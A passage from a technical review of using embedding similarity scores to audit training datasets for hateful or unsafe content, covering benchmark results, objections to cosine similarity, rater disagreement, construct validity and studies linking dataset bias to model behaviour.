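The harder version adds between 66 and 121 safe refusals, in which a model declines a toxic request. In one example, the request asks how to treat women as the Taliban do, and the model refuses, noting that this treatment is widely condemned as oppressive. Developers include such examples in training data to make models safer, so a filter that removes them works against that purpose.

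The similarity method, Rep-Sim, feeds each entry to a language model rather than a sentence encoder and takes the last token's hidden state at the last layer (a list of numbers the model computes internally). It then averages the cosine similarities between this hidden state and those of the exemplars, which is the mean rule without a contrast set.

The benchmark measures success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves down the ranking one entry at a time. The area is roughly the average of the precision values at the ranks where unsafe examples appear. If the only two unsafe examples rank first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first rank and 0.5 at the fourth, so the area is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the prevalence of unsafe examples, which here is less than 0.01.

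The table gives the results for Rep-Sim with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses. The last column is a point of comparison, explained below.

| Source of unsafe examples | Rep-Sim, before and after adding refusals | WildGuard, before and after | Recognising the source alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.989 → 0.602 | 0.560 → 0.551 | 0.60 |
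| XSTest-response | 0.999 → 0.638 | 0.930 → 0.928 | 0.35 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.980 → 0.514 | 0.989 → 0.972 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.989 → 0.585 | 0.827 → 0.817 | 0.45 |

Without refusals, similarity looks almost perfect and beats the classifier. But the exemplars and the hidden examples came from the same dataset, and the harmless conversations came from a different one. A method could therefore do very well by recognising the style of the source, without recognising harm.

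If a method recognised the source perfectly but couldn't tell a harmful answer from a refusal, it would rank the 97 unsafe examples and 66 refusals in the harder ToxicChat test at the top in random order. It would score about 97/163, or 0.60. Rep-Sim scored 0.602. It beat this baseline on the other two datasets, so it could partly separate harm from refusal, though much less well than its original scores suggested. Jiao and colleagues also attribute the drop to similarities of style.

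Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. With one model of about a billion parameters, Rep-Sim's average fell from 0.672 on the easier test to 0.498 on the harder one. With another model of about that size, it fell from 0.759 to 0.597. Rep-Sim scored much higher on the easier test with the 8-billion-parameter model, but on the harder test it did no better than with the second smaller model.

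Adding the refusals hardly changed the classifiers' performance, although some performed poorly to begin with. OpenAI's moderation tool averaged 0.269 before the refusals were added and 0.253 after. On ToxicChat, WildGuard still performed slightly worse than Rep-Sim even with the refusals included. WildGuard may also have had an advantage on XSTest-response, since the same team released both.

The exact figures may not carry over to sentence encoders. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that training makes the cosine between two hidden states measure similarity in meaning.

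### Objections from geometry

Some critics object to the cosine itself. One concern is the narrow cone into which trained encoders crowd their embeddings. As a simple model, suppose each embedding has length 1 and combines a direction shared by all texts with a part of its own, at right angles to that direction. If the shared direction accounts for 90 percent of the squared length, then

cosine of two texts = 0.9 + 0.1 × cosine of their own parts

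Two unrelated texts, whose own parts have a cosine of 0, score 0.90, while two related texts, whose own parts have a cosine of 0.4, score 0.94. The crowding shrinks the differences between scores but keeps their order, so in this model it is a problem for thresholds but not for rankings.

Rankings become less accurate when some texts' embeddings align more closely with the shared direction than others. A bland exemplar that pointed exactly along it would have a cosine of √0.9, or 0.949, with every entry, higher than the 0.94 from an exemplar that is actually related. Under the nearest-exemplar rule, the bland exemplar could be the closest match for most of the corpus.

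Points close to almost everything are called hubs, and they tend to appear in spaces with many dimensions. An auditor can look for them by counting, for each exemplar, how many entries are closer to it than to any other exemplar. Subtracting the average embedding weakens the direction the embeddings share, but it can also reverse real differences, as Liu and Shu found with short stories.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection, that some cosines are arbitrary. They study simple linear models like those that recommend films. These models give each viewer and each film a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the viewer will like the film. Multiplying the second number in every viewer's vector by 10 and dividing the second number in every film's vector by 10 leaves all the predictions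 unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two films.

The rescaling does change the cosines between films. Films at (1, 1) and (1, -1) have a cosine of 0, but after the rescaling they lie at (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1) and have a cosine of 0.98. If training optimises only the predictions, it does not favour either version. In other models that Steck and colleagues studied, the cosines depend on regularisation, a penalty on large numbers. They warn that deep models combine several kinds of regularisation, which has unintended effects on the cosines. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument to any reversible linear change of coordinates, which preserves the information in the vectors but can alter their cosines.

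Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem disappears if training holds every vector to length 1, because the rescaling above would break that rule. CLIP and many sentence encoders are trained this way. Scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the training may already have stretched some directions and shrunk others.

This reply largely answers the objection for modern sentence encoders, but it doesn't cover hidden states such as those in DATE-LM. Bouhsine also argues that cosines from encoders trained this way reflect "genuine semantic relationships", but that doesn't follow from the mathematics. Fixing the scale makes the cosine well defined, yet the encoder can still place an opinion next to its opposite.

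### Contrast sets and learned projections

The easiest remedy is a contrast set that includes texts likely to be mistaken for offensive ones, such as condemnations, news reports and refusals. An experiment by He and colleagues with safe answers suggests that this can have a large effect on a ranking.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a related method to classify opinions. For each topic, it computes one average embedding for human-written texts in favour and another for those against, then compares every new text with both. It also instructs the encoders to classify the text's stance on that topic.

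Schröder and colleagues point out that scores from a contrast set are still hard to compare between encoders, because the distance between the two centroids limits the score and differs from one encoder to another.

An auditor with some labelled examples can do better than subtraction. Blair and colleagues left their best encoder unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a projection for each topic that reduced every embedding to 20 numbers. Distances between the reduced embeddings identified the faithful paraphrase 81.1 percent of the time, up from 48.3 percent with cosine similarity. The original embeddings therefore contained the writers' stance, but other information outweighed it. On ordinary opinions, about 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough for the projection to match an encoder the team had fine-tuned for this task.

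### Do newer encoders separate stance from topic?

Fine-tuning on difficult examples helps some encoders more than others. When Blair and colleagues trained their four encoders on synthetic rewrites, the best rose from 48.3 to 80.0 percent and another from 26.7 to 78.7 percent. The other two reached only 32.8 and 27.4 percent, so they still preferred the reversed opinion at least two-thirds of the time.

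Some newer encoders accept instructions, so an auditor could in principle ask for text that takes a particular stance. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed three encoders to find arguments that support or attack a given claim. The strongest was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a 2025 encoder built on a large language model, but 39.7 percent of the arguments it returned were about the right claim and took the wrong side. Deleting the words that specified the side from the instruction hardly changed its cosine similarities.

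After fine-tuning on arguments from both sides, the encoder's error fell to 2 percent on held-out arguments from the same dataset, and from 33.5 to 3.9 percent on a separate dataset. But the encoder no longer separated texts well enough by subject, a problem Sparacino and colleagues call "topical collapse". In one test, the share of results that took the requested side but on the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. A bias audit would have the equivalent problem if its encoder detected hostility but gave similar embeddings to an attack on immigrants and an angry complaint about parking.

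They reduced the problem by adding training examples about other claims, along with rewrites that reversed an argument but kept most of its words. With both changes, 84.5 percent of the results on the separate dataset were right about both claim and stance. The two older encoders did less well, and got worse at stance as they got better at subject.

These results suggest that a good encoder can learn to separate stance from topic, but that instructions alone aren't enough. The results concern opinions and arguments, so an auditor would still need to test the encoder on abuse.

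### Adding a classifier

A similarity score can also pick out candidates for a slower model to read, but that model needs training for the task. Sparacino and colleagues tried a general-purpose reranker, which reads the request and each candidate together instead of comparing their embeddings. It reduced the original Qwen encoder's error only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. When they applied it to the fine-tuned encoder's results, it raised the error from 2 to 35.3 percent, undoing most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

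A classifier trained on harmful content is a better choice, given how little the refusals affected WildGuard. It can remove many false alarms, but it never receives the entries that the first stage missed, which would probably include the polite remark about handwriting. Auditors can estimate how much they are missing by also running the classifier on a random sample of low-scoring entries, although the classifier will miss some harmful entries too.

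Pan and colleagues first used a classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to find unsafe exemplars. It picked out fewer than 200 candidates from more than 40,000 training examples, which included safe refusals, and people removed the false alarms. The researchers then ranked the whole dataset by similarity to the confirmed examples, comparing gradients instead of embeddings. This combination outperformed the existing tools they tested for detecting unsafe examples, including Llama-Guard-3-8B itself, by up to 7.5 percent in area under the precision-recall curve.

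## Do the scores agree with people's judgements and experience of harm?

Similarity scores agree with people's judgements more in some cases than in others, and researchers have rarely compared them with the abuse that people report. Few auditors have published human ratings of the entries they scored, so most of the evidence comes from related methods: a classifier built on embeddings, a similarity score for single words, and psychological research that compares texts with questionnaire items. The psychological research uses the method closest to dataset scoring, and its results range from worse than guessing to fairly good, depending on the encoder and the concept.

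### What construct validity requires

A score needs several kinds of evidence before anyone can treat it as a measure of harm. Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, describe four kinds of construct validity, which translate to a similarity audit as follows:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | In a similarity audit |
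|---|---|---|
| Content | The measure covers every relevant part of the concept | The exemplars include threats, stereotypes and polite contempt, for all the groups concerned |
| Convergent | It correlates highly with other measures of the same concept | Entries with high scores also get high ratings from people |
| Discriminant | It correlates weakly with measures of different concepts | Scores don't simply follow length, subject or swear words |
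| Predictive | It predicts an outcome that it ought to predict | High-scoring entries draw more complaints from users |

A similarity score that correlates with human ratings of offensiveness has convergent validity, but a count of swear words would probably correlate with those ratings too. The discriminant test shows whether the score measures anything more than such a count does. Auditors could easily skip this test, because the correlation alone is simple to report.

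Fang and colleagues point out that content validity is hard to judge for embeddings, because the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. The exemplars are ordinary text, though, so people can judge those. Psychologists do this for questionnaires with the content validity ratio. If n of N judges call an item essential, then

ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If nine of ten people from a targeted group call an exemplar essential, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8. If five do, the ratio is 0.

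In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) tested whether encoders could replace such judges. Ten psychology graduates and several encoders matched the items of two personality questionnaires to the traits they measure. The graduates did better than the encoders on the questionnaire that describes behaviour, but worse on the one made of short descriptive phrases. People may therefore be hardest to replace when a text implies something without naming it, as much polite abuse does.

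### How to check a score against people

An auditor who collects ratings only for the top-scoring entries will find false alarms but not the harmful entries that the score missed. Sampling from the whole score range is better. Because most entries in a web corpus are harmless, the auditor can oversample high-scoring entries and correct for this with weights. Without the weights, the correlation between scores and ratings will usually look too strong, because the sample contains a larger share of extreme entries than the corpus does.

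The sample should also vary vocabulary independently of score, since vocabulary may affect the score. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) selected 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration for *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, a study of how people judge racism. They took 500 comments from each combination of sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and vocabulary (offensive or not). An auditor could likewise sample from each combination of score band and presence or absence of swear words. The most informative entries would be those with high scores and no swear words, and those with low scores and several swear words.

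Raters shouldn't see the scores or be able to guess them from the order of the entries. Someone who knows that a computer has flagged a comment may read it less charitably.

The raters should also include members of the groups that the entries target. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, analysed ratings of about 50,000 comments and allowed for how hateful each comment was. When a comment targeted Black people rather than white people, the odds of a higher rating were 1.42 times as large for a typical Black rater and 0.97 times as large for a typical white rater. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, report that raters' beliefs matter as well as their identity. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, argue that raters who belong to the group under discussion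 give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters.

The survey should ask separately whether a comment is offensive and whether it is harmful, since people may be harmed by a politely worded stereotype but not by an obscene rant. Sachdeva and colleagues examined a comment claiming that women don't need to be funny to find sexual partners. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally agreed that it wasn't hate speech. A survey that asked only about hate speech would not have shown this difference.

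Even a question about harm collects only opinions, so the answers can support the judgement claim but not the abuse claim.

The last requirement is a test of whether the score adds anything to simpler measures. A partial correlation gives the relationship between two measures after removing what each shares with a third. Let a be the correlation between the scores and the harm ratings, b the correlation between the scores and the number of swear words, and c the correlation between the ratings and the number of swear words. Then

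partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.7 and c is 0.6. The partial correlation is 0.08/0.57, or 0.14, so swear words account for most of the original correlation of 0.5. The auditor can control for subject and length at the same time with a regression.

This test can be too strict, because swear words are part of what makes some entries harmful. A low partial correlation means a word list would do nearly as well, but the entries the score flags may still be harmful.

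### A corpus with a continuous scale of hate

Auditors can use some existing ratings. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which meets several of the requirements above. The corpus contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by paid workers in the United States.

The public version of *Measuring Hate Speech* contains 135,556 ratings, a figure people often mistake for the number of comments. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, 7,912 people rated 39,565 comments, an average of 3.4 ratings per comment. The full collection has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters.

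Kennedy and colleagues first estimated how likely each comment was to mention an identity group and how hateful it was. They sorted the comments into five bins and oversampled those likely to contain hate speech or support for a group. Every comment had some chance of selection, whatever words it contained, so researchers can weight the sample to represent the original population.

Raters answered ten questions about each comment, covering matters such as insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. To combine the answers, Kennedy and colleagues used a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the examiner. Let pₖ be the probability that a rater chooses answer k to a question, where higher answers mean more hateful. Then

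log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the answer below. If one rater's α is one unit higher than another's, that rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers are 37 percent (e⁻¹) of the other's. To separate reluctant raters from mild comments, the model needs several people to rate the same comments, so each person rated 20 ordinary comments, which other people also rated, and six from a shared reference set.

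θ is the comment's position on a continuous scale. Scores above 0.5 roughly correspond to hate speech, scores below -1 to counterspeech or support for a group, and scores in between to neutral or ambiguous comments. The lower end is especially useful for testing similarity scores, since counterspeech often shares its subject and wording with the hate speech it responds to.

The corpus also provides benchmarks for similarity scores. Jigsaw's toxicity score correlated with the scale at 0.655, and its "identity attack" score at only 0.423, although that name sounds closer to hate speech. A language model the team trained on the corpus reached 0.84. A similarity score with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore do worse than Jigsaw's general toxicity classifier.

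### Siding with the machine

Yang (2024), in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, used this corpus to study where people and a machine disagree. Yang trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the comments from NV-Embed-v2, then the top encoder on a widely used benchmark. The classifier gave the same label as the human rater for 94.14 percent of the test set. Yang then reread a random sample of the disagreements and agreed with the classifier on 70 percent of them.

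To find out what the disputes were about, Yang used cosine similarity ratios. The method takes a word, in this case a racial slur, and averages the embeddings of the words around it, adjusted by a standard transformation, in each of two groups of comments. If g₁ and g₂ are the results and f is the embedding of some other word, then

ratio = cos(f, g₁) / cos(f, g₂)

A high ratio means f is more typical of the slur's surroundings in the first group. When g₁ came from disputed comments that people had labelled as targeting Black people, the words with the highest ratios were swear words. Many of these comments were short, obvious abuse that the classifier had missed, though it did better than people on long comments. The ratio compares a word's surroundings in two groups of comments, so it isn't a similarity score for entries.

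The 94 percent figure isn't evidence for similarity scores either, because the classifier learned from many labels which features of the embeddings to use, while cosine similarity uses all of them.

It is also unclear how hard the task was. Yang calls the model a hate speech classifier, but the later analysis takes the human judgements from a column that records whether a comment targets Black people. If the classifier learned that label, it was mainly identifying the comment's subject. Sachdeva and colleagues count 19,686 ratings of comments targeting Black people, so always answering "no" would probably have been right about 85 percent of the time.

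Yang doesn't report how the data were divided into training and test sets. The corpus has several ratings of most comments, so ratings of the same comment could have ended up in both sets. Suppose 80 percent of the ratings were randomly assigned to training. If a comment had four ratings and one was in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three was in the training set would be over 99 percent. The classifier would then have been tested largely on comments it had already learned from. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) avoided this problem with the same corpus by keeping all the ratings of a comment together when dividing the data.

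The relabelling is even weaker evidence. Yang, the paper's only author, reports no second relabeller and doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 50, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about 13 percentage points either way. Another person might also have agreed with the original raters more often.

There is also a simpler explanation for the 70 percent. A classifier trained on thousands of people's labels learns the typical label, so many of its disagreements with individual raters will be cases where the rater's label was unusual. Anyone with fairly ordinary views would tend to agree with the classifier in those cases, even if it were no better at interpreting the comments than the average rater. Yang also didn't relabel comments on which the classifier and the rater agreed, so errors they shared went unnoticed.

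### How disagreement limits a correlation

People can disagree widely about what counts as abuse. In the study by Cucco and colleagues, ten people each labelled all 3,000 comments as racist or not. The most lenient called 379 of them racist and the strictest 1,575. They unanimously labelled only 5.2 percent of the comments racist and 23.8 percent not racist. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

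Some of this disagreement is about what counts. Zhang and Çöltekin cite a comment that condemns men who use demeaning words for their girlfriends, and repeats the words. Three people rated it 0 (not offensive) and two rated it 2 (offensive). The average is 0.8, which looks like mild offence, although nobody chose the middle option. To identify such splits, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index:

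index = 2 × the smaller of (share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

For this comment, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. An auditor could use the index to find entries whose average rating is misleading.

Random disagreement lowers the correlation that even a perfect score can reach. Suppose each rating is the sum of a true value, T, and an error unrelated to either T or the similarity score. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from T. The errors add to the spread of the ratings but not to their relationship with the score, so

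observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

If the score contains random error too, its reliability goes under the root as well:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score)

If the labels have a reliability of 0.5 and the score is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. Psychologists call this attenuation.

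Averaging several raters raises the ceiling. If one rating has a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.5, this gives

| Raters per entry | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

If we treat the alpha of 0.389 as the reliability of a single label, the highest correlation a score could be expected to reach with the ratings in the racism study would be 0.62 with one rater and 0.93 with the average of all ten.

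Low correlations aren't always due to noisy labels. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94 percent for their scale, which puts the ceiling at 0.97. A similarity score with a correlation of 0.4 on that corpus would have to find another excuse. (The reliability is partly a result of the sampling, which spread the comments widely between hate and support. In an ordinary web corpus, where most entries are neutral, the same raters would be less reliable.)

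The formula also treats all disagreement as error. Cucco and colleagues found two groups of raters with systematically different ideas of racism, whose severity scores correlated at only 0.60. Adding more raters from both groups makes the average more precise, but it may match neither group's view. An auditor who finds such a split should report the score's correlation with each group's judgements separately.

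### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have developed a similar method that uses questionnaire items as the exemplars. A passage counts as expressing collectivism if its embedding is close to those of items such as "I put my family's needs first". *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) applies this method to Classical Chinese, scoring each paragraph by its mean cosine similarity to all the items of a questionnaire. With a fine-tuned encoder, the method did better than word lists on every task and better than GPT-4 on most.

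*Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) reports a stricter test. Three people with training in Ottoman history labelled 440 court records for honour, individualism and collectivism. The researchers scored the records by their similarity to sentences expressing each concept, using sentences expressing its opposite as the contrast set.

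The table gives results for two encoders, before and after the team adapted them to Ottoman legal language. Each result is the chance that a record with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Honour | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa (Ottoman version), before | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Ottoman version), after | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
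| BERTurk, before | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| BERTurk, after | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Agreement between the experts (alpha) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

One of the two original encoders ranks records fairly well for honour and very badly for individualism, while the other does roughly the reverse. Someone who tested only one encoder on one concept could have concluded that the method works or that it fails, depending on which pair they chose.

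Noisy labels don't explain the encoders' failures. The experts agreed most about individualism and least about collectivism, which one expert found in 205 of the 440 records and another found in 29. Yet three of the four encoders did worse on individualism than on collectivism.

An auditor also can't assume that an encoder which excels at a general test, such as finding related documents, will be good at measuring abuse. After the adaptation, BERTurk matched a one-sentence summary to the right court record about 84 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. Its result for honour improved greatly, but its result for individualism fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

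On individualism, a language model that read the records did better. Qwen 3.8 27B, given a few labelled examples, had an average accuracy of 0.83 across records with and without the concept. Without the examples, its average accuracy was 0.51.

In *COMPASS 2.0*, Lin (2026) tested whether similarity adds anything beyond subject and length. Lin scored what people said in clinical interviews by its similarity to the items of a depression questionnaire, then compared the scores with those people's own answers to it. Their answers are closer to experience than a stranger's rating would be. Lin also tried an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another.

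The table shows the correlations with people's own answers, before and after controlling for the number of answers, the number of words and how much each person talked about the questionnaire's topics.

| Method | 189 participants, before and after | 86 other participants, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, MiniLM encoder | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.39 → 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity, bge encoder | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.40 |
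| Entailment model | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.49 |

In the second group, the bge encoder's original correlation was nearly as high as the entailment model's, but it fell further after the controls. MiniLM lost most of its correlation. The entailment model's correlation probably fell less because the model distinguishes having a symptom from mentioning it. In one example, an utterance had a cosine of 0.68 with a statement about therapy and 0.71 with its reverse, while the entailment model scored the two at 0.09 and -0.99.

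Auditors could use Lin's remedy, an entailment model, to test whether an entry endorses a hostile claim about a group, but they would need to check those results against people's judgements too.

Lin also found agreement that contains no information about individuals. Questionnaire items whose scores correlated across the interviews also tended to correlate in people's answers. When Lin shuffled the answers so that each interview was paired with another person's, this agreement did not change, because it depended only on the relationships between items. The correlations with each person's own answers disappeared. An auditor can run a similar check by shuffling the human ratings among the entries. If the reported agreement remains, it isn't evidence that the score identifies the right entries.

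### Comparing scores with reported abuse

The best-known attempt to compare similarity with people's experience of abuse is *SOS* (Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), which uses single words. It studies "systematic offensive stereotyping", defined as a systematic association between profanity and marginalised groups in word embeddings. Companies and researchers often keep the text used to train such embeddings private, so the embeddings offer an indirect way to examine it.

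The metric works as follows:

1. Average the vectors of 279 swear words.
2. Compute the cosine between this centroid and each of a list of neutral identity words, such as "woman", "lesbian" or "Mexican".
3. Rescale the cosines so that the lowest identity word gets 0 and the highest gets 1.
4. Average the results for each group.

Elsafoury and colleagues applied it to 15 sets of word embeddings. In 14 of them, marginalised groups had a higher average score than men, straight people and white ethnic groups combined. In the other set, the two averages were almost equal.

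*SOS* then compares the scores for three groups with a survey of people aged 15 to 30, carried out in 2013 and 2014. In the United States, 61 percent of LGBTQ respondents, 60 percent of those from non-white ethnic groups and 44 percent of women had experienced online hate or extremism. The paper concludes that the metric correlates strongly and positively with these figures. Another abstract of the paper says more cautiously that the correlation is positive "in most cases".

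The paper plots the correlations as colours without printing the numbers, but its tables contain enough information to calculate them. These are four of the 15:

| Source of the embeddings | Women | LGBTQ people | Non-white ethnic groups | Correlation with the US survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.293 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia and news | 0.435 | 0.669 | 0.234 | 0.10 |
| Twitter | 0.679 | 0.454 | 0.464 | -1.00 |
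| 4chan and 8chan | 0.880 | 0.616 | 0.326 | -0.82 |

Across all 15, eight correlations are positive and seven are negative, with a median of 0.10. That is far from a strong positive relationship.

Each correlation is also based on only three groups, which is too few to tell a real relationship from chance. If scores were random and followed a bell curve, about 29 percent of such correlations would be above 0.9 or below -0.9. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation across three groups must be above 0.997 or below -0.997. Three of the 15 correlations meet this threshold, and one of those is negative.

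Women reported the least abuse in the survey. Elsafoury and colleagues therefore defend the mixed results, arguing that the correlation should be positive when an embedding associates women least with profanity and negative when it associates women most with it. Their metric shows this pattern more consistently than the four older metrics they tested, although three of the older ones had more positive correlations with the survey.

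But the pattern is largely arithmetic. Two of the three survey figures are almost equal, so the correlation depends mostly on whether an embedding's score for women is below or above its scores for the other two groups. The same would be true of random scores. The surveys from Finland, Germany and Britain add little, because women reported the least abuse in all of them and the other two groups were never more than four percentage points apart.

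Step 3 of the metric also rescales the scores so that every set of embeddings has one identity word at 0 and one at 1, however weak its association with profanity is overall. The scores can therefore show which groups are closer to swear words within one set, but not whether one set is more offensive than another. The paper does compare sets, and describes as notable that embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news have the highest score for LGBTQ people, but the rescaling alone could produce that result.

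The researchers acknowledge that other word lists might give different scores, that they studied only English and groups marginalised in Western societies, and that a low score doesn't prove the absence of bias. They also call for more data on the abuse that groups receive. (Whether the scores predict the errors of hate speech classifiers is a separate question.)

*Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023) repeated the comparison with three language models. This version replaces cosine similarity with a measure of how often a model assigns an identity word a higher probability after an insult than after a compliment. The correlations with the US survey, again calculated from the published tables, are about 1.00, 0.85 and 0.55, but they rely on the same survey and the same three groups.

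A stronger test would use many more groups and compare a corpus with abuse from the same platform and period. With 20 groups, a correlation of about 0.44 would be enough for statistical significance. Even then, a correlation between group averages wouldn't show that the high-scoring entries were the abusive ones. To check this, an auditor could compare the scores of individual posts with complaints from the people the posts targeted, allowing for the many people who never complain.

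## Do the scores predict how a model trained on the data behaves?

Similarity scores sometimes predict how a trained model will behave, but often because they reflect something other than offensive content. In one experiment, training a chat model on the harmless entries most similar to harmful examples made it much more willing to answer harmful requests, and most of those entries were lists. When the same researchers scored school maths problems this way, the low-scoring problems made the model more harmful than the high-scoring ones did. Scores that estimate how training on an entry would change the model have been more reliable.

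### Word-level scores and the systems built on them

Researchers first studied this question with embeddings of single words. Developers train these embeddings on a corpus and then build other systems on them, such as hate speech detectors. If a bias score for the embeddings predicted the bias of the finished system, an auditor could assess that bias without building the system.

The best-known score of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It needs two sets of target words, such as stereotypically male jobs (T₁) and stereotypically female jobs (T₂), and two sets of attribute words, such as male words (A₁) and female words (A₂). As in the contrast-set formula, which comes from this test, each target word t gets a score s(t), its mean cosine with the words in A₁ minus its mean cosine with the words in A₂. The test then compares the two sets of jobs:

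effect size = (mean of s over T₁ − mean of s over T₂) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Suppose "physician" scores 0.10, "engineer" 0.06, "secretary" -0.08 and "nurse" -0.12. The first two average 0.08 and the last two average -0.10. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.092, so the effect size is 0.18/0.092, or 1.95, close to the maximum of 2. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.95, because it measures how well the scores separate the two sets of jobs, not how large the scores are.

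In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings with different amounts of bias, built English and Spanish systems on them, and found that WEAT usually didn't correlate with the systems' bias. They advised researchers to measure the finished system instead. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the comparison was unfair because the tests covered different topics. For example, one WEAT word list contrasts maths with the arts, while WinoBias, a test of the finished systems, is about jobs. WinoBias tests programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It checks whether they do better on "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" than on the same sentence with "she".

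Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from the tests. They made 45 sets of embeddings with varying bias and built systems on each set.

| Word lists used for WEAT | Finished system | Correlation between WEAT and the system's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and pronouns from WinoBias | Pronoun resolution | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Older lists, such as maths and arts | Pronoun resolution | -0.22 to 0.11 |
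| Words from the hate speech data | Hate speech detection | -0.23 to 0.33 |

Matching the words to the task made a very large difference for pronouns and almost none for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because the pronoun program links a job to a gendered word, much as WEAT does, while a hate speech detector classifies a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

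The high correlations probably overstate what WEAT could do in an audit. To vary the bias, Katô and Miyao deleted sentences from the training text or moved word vectors directly, using an expanded version of the word lists they later used for scoring. Such changes should move the score and the system together, but two real corpora differ in many other ways. Even with embeddings that had a WEAT score of 0, a pronoun program did better on the stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 in F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

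Reducing a score can also make the system worse. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, applied two standard debiasing methods to three sets of embeddings and trained hate speech detectors on the results. One method, hard debiasing, finds the direction that separates words like "he" and "she" and removes it from words that ought to be neutral. On embeddings trained on Google News, it slightly improved all three gender bias scores. Yet the detector built on the debiased embeddings missed significantly more of the hate aimed at women, relative to hate aimed at men. Most of the other changes in missed hate were not statistically significant, so this could be an isolated result.

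The scores also ranked the embeddings differently. Before any treatment, the fastText embeddings scored worst on the two measures of stereotyping but best on the measure of negative sentiment towards women. The GloVe embeddings, which were trained on tweets, scored worst on sentiment.

### Hateful captions and racial bias in image models

Audits of the LAION image collections compared whole datasets with the models trained on them, but measured hateful content with a classifier instead of similarity scores. They are therefore evidence about whether a model's behavior depends on how hateful its training data is, but not about whether similarity scores predict that behavior. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) ran a hate speech classifier on the captions of LAION-400M and of LAION-2B-en, which is five times as large. The rate of hateful content was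 nearly 12 percent higher in the larger collection. The study then tested a model trained on each collection with photographs of faces. The model trained on the larger collection was about five times as likely to match the faces of Black men with the label "criminal".

A 2024 follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 models and found a less consistent pattern. Larger models trained on the bigger collection were 65 percent more likely to label a Black man a criminal than those trained on the smaller one, while smaller models were 20 percent less likely, even though the captions were the same. Because the study compared only two datasets, which also differ greatly in size, it can't show how much of any change came from the hateful captions.

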